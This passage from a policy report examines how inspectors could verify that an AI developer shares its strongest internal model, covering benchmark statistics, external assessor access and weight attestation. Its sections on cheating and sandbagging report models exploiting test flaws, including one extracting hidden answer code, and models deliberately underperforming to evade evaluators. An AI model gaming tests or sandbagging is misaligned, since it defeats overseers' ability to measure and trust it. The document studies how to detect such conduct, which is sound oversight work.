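where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The result is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.0025, or about 1,470 tasks per model.

Much of that effort goes into overcoming the chance that one model got harder tasks. If both attempt the same tasks, this problem disappears, and the only tasks that help to rank the models are those that one solves and the other fails. Suppose N5 alone solves 10% of the tasks and N4 alone solves 5%, so that they disagree on 15%. With *d* for the share of disagreements and *g* for the gap, the number of tasks is

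*n* = (1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − *g*²))² / *g*².

For *d* = 0.15 and *g* = 0.05, the inspector needs about 470 tasks.

About 70 of those tasks would produce a disagreement. *McNemar's test* compares the split with what a fair coin would give. If N5 wins 47 and N4 wins 23, the statistic is (47 − 23)/√70, or about 2.9, well above the 1.96 needed for significance. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) used the same test on 100 samples to confirm that a model was scoring below its ability, and counted only gaps of at least ten points. If results disagree on 15% of tasks, having an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap requires about 115 tasks, so 100 was reasonable for a gap that large but would be far too few for a five-point gap.

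Having each model attempt each task several times can reduce the number of tasks needed. The inspector can run each model against a second copy of itself to measure how often the two copies disagree by chance. If two copies of N4 disagree on 12% of tasks, and so do two copies of N5, chance accounts for most of the 15% disagreement between N4 and N5. If each model makes five attempts per task and is scored on the share that succeed, the inspector would need about 160 tasks instead of 470. Each model would make 800 attempts instead of 470, but computing time is often easier to get than good secret tasks.

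Reporting each field separately further raises the number of tasks needed. Testing five fields at 5% significance each would give an honest company a 23% chance of at least one false accusation. Testing each field at 1% keeps that chance below 5%, but then each field needs about 700 tasks if each model attempts each task once, or 3,500 tasks altogether.

### Setting a tolerance

A gap can be statistically significant but so small that the law shouldn't forbid it. In the example with 47 wins against 23, N5 leads by 5.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 8.6, so it is almost certainly stronger. But if the tolerance is five points, the inspector can't tell whether Northgate has exceeded it.

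The result therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. If the inspector must show that the gap exceeds five points, Northgate passes, and it would pass even more easily with a smaller test. If Northgate must show that the gap is below five points, it fails until it pays for more tasks. The burden seems better placed on the company, because it controls the models and would otherwise benefit from a bad test. Honest companies would then have to pay for larger tests. If two models are equally capable but get different results on 15% of tasks, the company has an 80% chance of proving that the gap is below five points with 470 tasks, and a 90% chance with 630. A company with a true gap of two points, well within the tolerance, would need about 1,300.

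A regulator could choose the tolerance by deciding how many months outsiders may lag behind the staff. Suppose Northgate's previous model, N3, came out six months before N4 and scores 50% on the same tasks, compared with N4's 60%. Ten points represent about six months of progress, so a one-month tolerance is about 1.7 points. Detecting a gap that small would take about 4,200 tasks at 15% disagreement. A regulator that can obtain only 500 good tasks can't enforce a one-month limit this way.

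METR's *time horizon* looks like a more natural unit. It is how long a task takes people when a model completes tasks of that length half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon of the best models doubled every four months in METR's original chart. At that rate, a model with a one-month lead would have a time horizon about 1.19 times as long.

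But equal ratios between time horizons don't always represent equal progress. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that the difficulty of a task for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This matters less for the strongest models, because their horizons are much longer, but the estimates for those models are very uncertain. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives an estimate of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The ends of that interval are almost eleven months of progress apart. Comparing the internal and shared models on the same tasks would be more precise, but probably not precise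 enough to enforce a limit of one month.

### When refusals count as failures

The independent tests of Fable 5 show how much a score can depend on how testers handle refusals. Testers who connected to the model directly could count a refused request as a failure or pass it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own apps passed refused requests to Opus 4.8 automatically, and testers had to check a separate log to see when this had happened.

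Vals AI, a testing company, published Fable's scores both with and without Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable refused. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% with Opus 4.8's help and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Its rank fell from second to 94th. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied correct answers to at least 37% of the questions, so neither score measures how much science Fable knows. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

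Leaving out the refused tasks doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining tasks are not a random sample. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable refused about 35% of the tasks. It passed 22.8% of those it handled alone, close to the 23.8% that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored. Fable scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% when the results also included the tasks that Opus 4.8 had done in part or in full.

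An inspector should record whether the shared model solved each task, failed it, refused it or passed it to a substitute model. In runs with normal safeguards, the score should reflect what the recipient gets, so a refusal counts as a failure. A correct answer from a substitute counts as a success for the service but not for the declared model. Runs without safeguards measure the shared model's own ability.

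*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* objects that neither kind of score is enough, because a score without the normal safeguards describes a model the public can't use, and a score with them can change whenever Anthropic adjusts them. Running both versions answers the first objection. The inspector has to repeat the runs with normal safeguards at irregular intervals to address the second.

### Tests that are too easy

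Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* explains that two models that solve every task get equal scores, even if one is much stronger. Testers call such a test *saturated*. Differences between models become harder to detect well before scores reach 100%. On an easier test where N4 scored 97%, N5 would score about 97.6% if it kept the same advantage in the odds of success. Detecting that difference with separate samples would take roughly 13,000 tasks per model, instead of 1,470.

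METR has been running out of tasks hard enough to measure the most capable models. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts only 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. It relied partly on information from Anthropic to judge that the model was roughly on trend.

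A matched test needs only enough tasks on which the two models differ, not an upper limit. Even so, 38 tasks are very few. If the models disagreed on 30% of them, the gap would have to be at least 24 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The most informative tasks are those the shared model solves about half the time. An inspector can find them by first running N4 on a larger collection, but must then run N4 again for the comparison. Suppose N4 would solve a task on half its attempts, and the inspector kept the task because N4 had failed it once. Counting that failure in the comparison would make N4 look weaker than it is.

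Harder tasks cost more to write. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that GPQA's cost of about $100,000 shocked many academics in 2024, and predicts that costs will keep rising as models improve. METR's method also involves paying people to do the tasks so that it can time them. A matched test can skip this expense because it compares the models with each other.

On 20 November 2026, METR released new measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, the models did worse than people at scoring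 philosophical arguments.

The update matters for a duty to share because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Two models could be equal on such tasks but differ in judgement, which is much of what a legislator or auditor would want from them. A high index score doesn't guarantee good results on real work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of its capability index.

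A matched test should therefore include work that people have to judge. Graders could compare N4's and N5's answers in pairs without knowing which model wrote which. If they preferred N5's answer 60% of the time, about 195 pairs would be enough to detect the preference with 80% power. Longer pieces of work would make each comparison slow and expensive.

### Models that cheat

Sometimes a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than it had for any other public model tested with the same software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

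| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond METR's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Under METR's usual rule, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes.

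In a matched test, cheating can reverse the ranking. Suppose N4 solves 60% of the tasks and never cheats. N5 could honestly solve 65%, but it cheats on a random tenth of the tasks. N5 scores 58.5% if cheating counts as failure, which makes it look weaker than N4, and 68.5% if cheating counts as success. METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure is sensible for most purposes, but here it would help a company that wanted its internal model to look unremarkable.

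The inspector should publish the score under each rule, repair the flaw and have both models repeat the task. To find the flaws, the inspector has to read what the models did, including their reasoning if the company provides it, as OpenAI did for METR. Both models must also get identical instructions, because METR thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

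### Detecting a model that scores below its ability

Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test *sandbagging*. If N5 sandbagged, it could look no better than N4. *Propensities Please* (2026) explains that sandbagging is difficult to detect because testers have to compare the model's score with an ability they may not know.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, organised a contest to find out how well testers can detect sandbagging. As Taylor and colleagues describe, one team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, built to underperform on at least one test. The other three were honest, though some had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might cause false alarms. A second team of three or four people had to find the sandbaggers, using the models' weights and test results and a weaker model known to be honest. To win, they had to be at least 90% confident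 that each sandbagger was sandbagging, be no more than 50% confident that any honest model was, and present clear evidence.

In the main contest, the detectors first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use *probes*, simple classifiers that check a model's internal calculations for signs of deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each honest model was sandbagging, and the only model they recommended for use was a sandbagger.

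Reading the answers misled the team partly because they expected too much of the models. One honest model was no more capable than the weak model they used for comparison, but they found it suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. Prompting was also unreliable, because irrelevant prompts sometimes raised honest models' scores as much as the sandbaggers'. The probes gave consistently high readings for one sandbagger across many tests, but they also gave false alarms, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

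The detectors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They fine-tuned a model on a single correct example from a test and checked whether its score on that test jumped. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed and persuaded them that one honest model was probably honest. But their confidence about the other sandbagger fell from 93% to 49%, because they had no time to try the method on the one test where that model underperformed. Later analysis found that the training would have raised the model's score by about 35 points. The detectors finished with two correct out of five.

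The same training raised one honest model's score on GPQA Diamond by 10 points, so a jump in score doesn't prove sandbagging. The contest had only one team of detectors and a few models, so it can't provide reliable error rates. In an easier trial, the detectors identified one of two sandbaggers and accused none of the honest models. The main contest is closer to what an inspector might face, because the opposing team tried hard to win, as a developer determined to fool its evaluators would.

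An inspector enforcing a duty to share, however, only has to find out what N5 can do, not prove why its first score was low. The inspector could give both models the same training on one correct example of each type of task, then test them again on new tasks. If N4 rises from 62% to 66% and N5 rises from 62% to 78%, N5 is the stronger model on those tasks, whether or not it was sandbagging before. The inspector needs an example of each type because training on one type may not bring out a model's ability on another. The company would also have to let the inspector train copies of its internal model.

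Work since the contest has added other clues, none decisive. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes directly asking several models known to sandbag, including the two from the institute's main contest, whether they underperform on tests. Ordinary models got the same questions for comparison. Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model from Meta, gave false admissions on 3 of 11 questions, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave them on 6, so an admission is weak evidence by itself.

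In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), researchers told a small Llama model to underperform on multiple-choice questions, and it gave one of two letters 58% of the time. A tester can look for this pattern by shuffling the options and checking whether the model keeps choosing the same letters regardless of what they stand for. According to the paper, a sufficiently sophisticated model could avoid this pattern.

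*Propensities Please* tests whether a model is willing to sandbag. It takes questions the model has answered correctly under ordinary conditions and checks whether the model fails them when they appear to measure a dangerous capability. This largely avoids the problem of not knowing the model's ability, but a model willing to sandbag may not have done so on the test an inspector cares about.

### Who chooses the internal model

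These methods apply only to the models in the test, and in practice the company chooses which internal model to provide. In its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) describes a comparison close to the one an inspector would make. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1, the public model at the time, on tasks with checkable answers. The observations dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot. METR published them on 9 November, and by Anthropic's own figures the company had a stronger internal model that month. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose the snapshot to mislead anyone. METR was testing the model that Anthropic planned to release.

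An inspector, rather than the company, could choose which internal model to test by using the company's compute ledger and usage logs. One approach is to pick a date the company doesn't know in advance and test whichever model staff used most for AI research in the previous month. Another is to give every listed checkpoint a short test and run the full comparison on the best few.

Both approaches depend on a complete list of models. If N5 is missing from Northgate's records, the company can offer N4 as its best internal model. The inspector would then compare N4 with itself and correctly find no difference in the weights.

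## Outside assessors given access to internal models

If Northgate leaves N5 out of the records it hands over, an outsider who tests N4 will not find N5. Someone working inside the company has a better chance, because N5 is part of its engineers' daily work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, has probably come closer to working inside a company than any other outside assessor. Early in 2026 four companies gave it access to internal models, and later that year its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR was studying how dangerous internal AI agents were and how fast AI research was going. Although it did not set out to test whether companies' records were complete, its experience shows how far an outsider could get.

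### The pilot at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers). The companies also supplied unpublished information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress had been. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks among the evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company and published a joint one on 19 May.

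METR assessed whole companies and intended to repeat the assessments periodically. It asked for the best model that existed during a set period, so the assessments also covered models that a company never meant to release. The federal pre-release tests don't cover those models.

The executive summary does not define "most capable", so a company might have been unsure whether to count a checkpoint from the night before, or a specialised model that beat the general one only at hacking. According to a summary of METR's full report, all four companies confirmed that the models they shared were their internal state of the art at the time. METR seems to have had little means of checking these statements, since the material it lists includes no inventory of checkpoints and no records of training jobs.

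METR could still have noticed if the shared model looked too weak for the progress the company described. It could also check the model against later announcements. Anthropic's staff began using the first version of Mythos on 24 February, eight days into the assessment period, so METR could ask afterwards whether that was the model it had received.

The same summary reports that METR found none of the shared models significantly more capable than the best publicly documented ones as of 19 May. This offers limited reassurance, because the assessment period had ended nine weeks earlier, which gave public models time to catch up. Publicly documented models are also not always available to the public, and Mythos Preview was not. A legislator without access to it had less capable models to use than Anthropic's staff did, even if the staff had nothing better than Mythos Preview.

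METR's time horizons can be used to roughly estimate the gap between internal and public models in March. The most capable agents METR evaluated had time horizons of more than two working days (about 16 hours). METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which went on sale in February. If the 16-hour agents were internal models, and time horizons double every four months, the gap was 4 × log₂(16/12), or about 1.7 months. Public models could have caught up by the time METR published.

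The lead could also have been longer, because 16 hours is a lower bound. METR thought its tests could still identify a much stronger model in this range but could not support precise comparisons, The Decoder reports. The figures are even less certain because the agent cheated in at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more.

### The price of voluntary access

METR couldn't compel companies to take part, so it offered terms they would accept. A company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its unpublished information. Four companies finished the pilot, but readers can't know whether any others started it and withdrew. This is a modest limitation for a research project, but the same terms would make an inspection to enforce a duty to share ineffective, because a company with a hidden model has the most reason to withdraw.

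Companies could also redact or anonymise their information. METR noted this publicly only where it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Because those conclusions concerned the danger from AI agents, a company could have removed a detail about how far ahead its internal model was, and METR might reasonably have thought the omission too minor to mention. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so readers cannot tell whose internal model was strongest.

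METR says it offered the silent exit and contested relatively few redactions because it needs good working relationships with the companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. A reader commented below the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR acknowledges on its website that its partner companies have given it model access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

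However, the companies had no right to approve the joint report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found the evidence inadequate (METR 2026). Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence supported it. Good relations with a company evidently don't prevent METR from criticising it publicly, but outsiders cannot see which criticisms METR decided to drop.

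### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much closer access to Anthropic's work in its second project. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff that worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data. Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic also gave METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews.

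METR's team worked from records and did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. It saw test scores for models Anthropic had never released and internal measurements from training.

METR ordered those models by the date each became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which let it place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. An inspector enforcing a duty to share would also want these dates, since the time between each date and the model's release is the head start that employees had. This head start was fifteen weeks for the first Mythos.

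However, a model that only a small team can use has no such date. Forethought worries most about a model reserved for a few people, so an inspector would need to know when *anyone* first used each model for real work.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny adds that a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. If the rate has doubled, a three-month internal lead now represents as much progress as a six-month lead did under the old trend. It would represent about four months of progress at 1.3 times the old rate and nine months at 3 times.

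Part of this estimate comes from the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, or tuned its models less closely to the tests than other companies did.

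Brinsa notes that the confidence interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. That choice mattered because the newest unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump. If Anthropic had left one of them out, METR's estimate could have changed, and the interval would not have accounted for the omission.

Private documents also showed METR that Anthropic's public account differed from its internal one. In August the company's public risk report described AI's boost to its research as significant but less than a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public statement was not false, but it omitted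 how close to a doubling Anthropic thought the boost might be. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An assessor looking for hidden models would need to make the same kind of comparison between a company's public list and its working papers. The assessor would also need records of computing power, where METR got less than it had planned. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. This check was the part of the project most like a compute ledger. A company with a duty to share its most capable model could not have the right to cancel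 such a check.

### What readers can conclude from a redacted report

Anthropic could redact any unpublished information from the final report, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". This included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some of it is hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

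Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is believable, because an estimate of how much a company has gained from better algorithms would show its rivals how much they were missing, and details of its bottlenecks might show them where to look. The secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, as did its limits on Fable's help with AI development.

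Four weeks later, Anthropic itself published pretraining losses and AECI scores for three unreleased models. It is unclear whether these included any of the redacted figures. If so, Anthropic had quickly changed its mind about how harmful it would be to disclose them.

Readers can still learn a good deal from METR's report because outsiders with relevant expertise saw the records, most of them reached the same estimate, and they published a range wide enough to show their uncertainty. They also criticised their host, so they are less likely to have softened everything to please it. But readers cannot repeat the reasoning. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict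 had reviewed that person's work. It added that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

These redactions would damage a verdict on sharing less than they would damage an estimate of research speed. An assessor could announce that Northgate had a stronger model than N4, and roughly how much stronger, without revealing anything about how Northgate had trained it. A rule could let companies redact the evidence but not the verdict. Somebody other than the assessor should still see the full evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that the public could get a summary or redacted version, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators get the full report.

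### The narrower evaluation of Mythos 5.2

METR also evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, under an arrangement much more typical for outside testers. METR could send requests to the model through an API, and Anthropic answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a researcher. METR based its comparison with Fable 5.1 mainly on what Anthropic had told it and on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

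The November assessment calls the same snapshot "Model 3 Early". METR therefore saw this model twice, first as a service it could query and then as one in a series of internal models. Only the second view could show which models came before and after it. METR refers readers to the November assessment for its broader understanding, because that assessment drew on much more internal information.

Other evaluations in the same period had similar limits. METR (2026) had ten business days of API access to Mythos 5.1, along with scores from Anthropic on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. It again had ten business days for Claude Opus 5.5, and METR (2026) warned that this work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Neither evaluation provides much evidence about models that Anthropic did not submit.

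METR had narrower access for the Mythos 5.2 summary than for the November assessment, and less freedom to publish. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it, but could only remove unpublished information from the assessment. Anthropic had still more control over an October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), because it could veto publication. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expected better terms in future.

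The observations in the Mythos 5.2 summary were also nearly seven weeks old by the time anyone could read them. At Anthropic's recent pace, its best model would have gained about three AECI points in that time.

### Levels of access and assurance

METR negotiated different terms for each of these projects, which makes it hard to tell how much any of them proves. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard levels of access, based on how much of the model an assessor can reach, how much the company explains about it and how long the assessor has. The levels are meant to fill a gap in the EU's code of practice, which asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

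- **AL1** is "black-box" access with minimal information. The assessor can send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning.
- **AL2** is "grey-box" access with substantial information. The assessor can see some of what happens inside the model, such as the probabilities it gives to different tokens.
- **AL3** is "white-box" access with comprehensive information. The assessor can examine all of the model's internal calculations and fine-tune it.

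These levels determine which tests an assessor can run. Measuring loss requires at least AL2, because a model's written answers don't show the probability it gave to each correct token. Fine-tuning a model to find out whether it is hiding an ability requires AL3. Time also limits testing. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the scheme's longest evaluations last more than twenty business days.

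But even AL3 is not enough to test completeness, because it only gives access to a model the company has already named. An assessor could examine every weight in N4 without learning anything about N5.

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Depending on the audit, they would give auditors access to training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, and staff. They define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, by how much an auditor has to take on trust. AAL-1 matches the best practice of January 2026, when the paper appeared. They recommend AAL-2, which relies less on the company's statements and covers more of the organisation, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider neither it nor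 AAL-3 feasible yet.

At AAL-2, an assessor could begin to test whether Northgate's list is complete. The assessor would probably find N5 in records of training and computing power if Northgate had logged it honestly and left it off the list because it was unfinished, but might not if Northgate had falsified the records or trained N5 somewhere else. Ruling out either would take AAL-4, which nobody can yet deliver. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic resemble AAL-2 in the range of material METR saw, but Anthropic could refuse requests and drop a check, which left METR more dependent on the company than an auditor should be.

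The paper also proposes that audit findings lapse when the facts behind them change, because a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. For Northgate, a finding might read, "No model stronger than N4 on 1 March, valid until another training job passes 10²⁵ FLOP." The scheduling software could notify the auditor when a job reached that size.

To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. An "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. Three of the paper's authors work at METR, which assesses AI models, so some assessors evidently see a need for stricter rules.

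### A resident and a visitor

Suppose Northgate, an AI developer, admits two outside assessors. One, the visitor, gets an API key (a password for sending requests to a model) for ten working days. The other, the resident, gets a desk and an account on the company's systems for a year.

The visitor can measure N4 carefully, and can compare it with N5 if Northgate provides both. But if Northgate doesn't disclose N5, the visitor will learn of it only if someone accidentally mentions it in an interview. The resident can open the job queue, which lists jobs running or waiting on the company's chips. A long job that saves checkpoints under an unfamiliar name is an obvious lead. The resident might also notice that the engineers' coding software sends requests to a model missing from the declared list.

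The resident may also find a training run that an inspector who only adds up computing power would miss, because a compute ledger cannot reveal a run smaller than the error in its total. The resident can pick random chip-hours from the year's log, open the code behind each one and ask which model it was for. The formula for spot-checking a training log also gives the chance that these traces hit a hidden model at least once. The table applies it to the hidden models from the ledger example.

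| Hidden model | Share of Northgate's year | Chance that 50 traces hit it | Traces for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 8% | 98% | 36 |
| N5's equal, trained with secret efficient methods | 2.6% | 73% | 114 |
| N4 with extra reinforcement learning | 0.8% | 33% | 373 |
| Small distilled model | 0.1% | 5% | About 3,000 |

In the third row, the resident would do about seven traces a week for a year, which seems manageable. In the last, software would probably have to do most of the reading. These figures assume that the log includes every job and that the resident can tell from the code what a job was training. Northgate could defeat the method by running N5 on rented chips that never appear in its queue.

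The developer could also limit what the resident assessor's account can see. Employee-level access may not reveal a hidden project, because a company that hides one from outsiders may well hide it from most of its staff too. The resident would need to see what the administrators of the whole cluster see.

Residents can also find faults that a company has missed. Before the eleven-week project, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic to test the software that monitors its AI agents. One gap, according to the summary of METR's full report, was that the software did not cover traffic from outside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Northgate's usage logs had a similar gap, they would miss engineers who reached N5 through a tool the logs didn't cover, even if nobody had meant to hide this use. Bot Mutiny mentions a comparable three-week exercise by METR and Redwood Research inside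 OpenAI.

Developers have reason to prefer visiting assessors to resident ones, who learn trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work with several companies could accidentally carry what they know from one to another. They suggest temporary accounts, separation of duties and on-site reading rooms, all of which other industries already use. After a year working alongside a company's staff, a resident may also be reluctant to accuse friends or may want a job there. Replacing residents regularly would help, though each new one would need time to learn the company's systems.

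Northgate's regulator could use both a resident assessor and a visiting one. The resident would look for models and choose which ones to test, and the visitor, who has no personal ties to Northgate's staff, would run the comparison. The visitor would still have to trust Northgate that the model labeled "N4" was the one its customers use.

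## Proving which weights are being served

A model's name is weak evidence of which weights are being served. Twice in 2025, a well-known test score turned out to come from a different model than the one the developer released.

In April 2025, Meta promoted its new model Llama 4 Maverick by citing its second place on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Meta had entered an "experimental chat version", which gave longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. LMArena tested the standard version a few days later, and it came 32nd. The scores on that leaderboard were close together, so the drop in quality was smaller than the ranks suggest. LMArena still said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised its entry to appeal to voters.

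Meta had also privately tested many versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 anonymous Meta models on the site in the month before the release. If 27 equally good models differ in score only by luck, the best score will be about two standard errors too high on average. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

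The other case involved OpenAI's o3. In December 2024, a preview version scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, and 88% with far more computing time. The o3 that went on sale in April 2025 scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) says OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that customers could not get as much computing time as the preview had used. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. These changes happened together, so the scores don't show how much each one lowered the results.

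In both cases, a fingerprint of the weights would have shown that the tested model was not the released one, but not that o3 also had less reasoning time.

### Hashes and attestation

The usual fingerprint is a *cryptographic hash*. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and finding a second file with the same hash should be infeasible. Northgate can publish N4's hash without revealing its weights. This commits the company to one exact file, and an inspector can later check whether a file matches the hash.

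The published hash doesn't show that N4 is the model answering requests. For that, Northgate could run it in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. The hardware signs a report of what it has loaded, using a key that leads back to the chip's manufacturer. This is *attestation*, and for N4 it could work as follows:

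1. The inspector tests N4 and records two hashes, one of the weights and one of the software that runs them.
2. The protected machine starts the software, which loads the weights and hashes them.
3. A recipient sends the machine a new random number.
4. The machine returns a signed report containing both hashes and the random number.
5. The recipient checks that the signature is genuine, that the hashes match the inspector's, and that the number is the one just sent. The last check stops Northgate from replaying an old report.

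*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the same three checks for software. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) also covers the weights, which its design hashes once at start-up so that later reports can reuse the hash.

Attestation need not slow a model down much. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same work with and without protection on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Protection slowed serving by about 1% to 3% with well-configured software, and by 30% to 40% with standard software they had not adapted. Training on all eight chips slowed by 10% to 13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives similar figures for serving: under 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and almost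 nothing for one with 70 billion.

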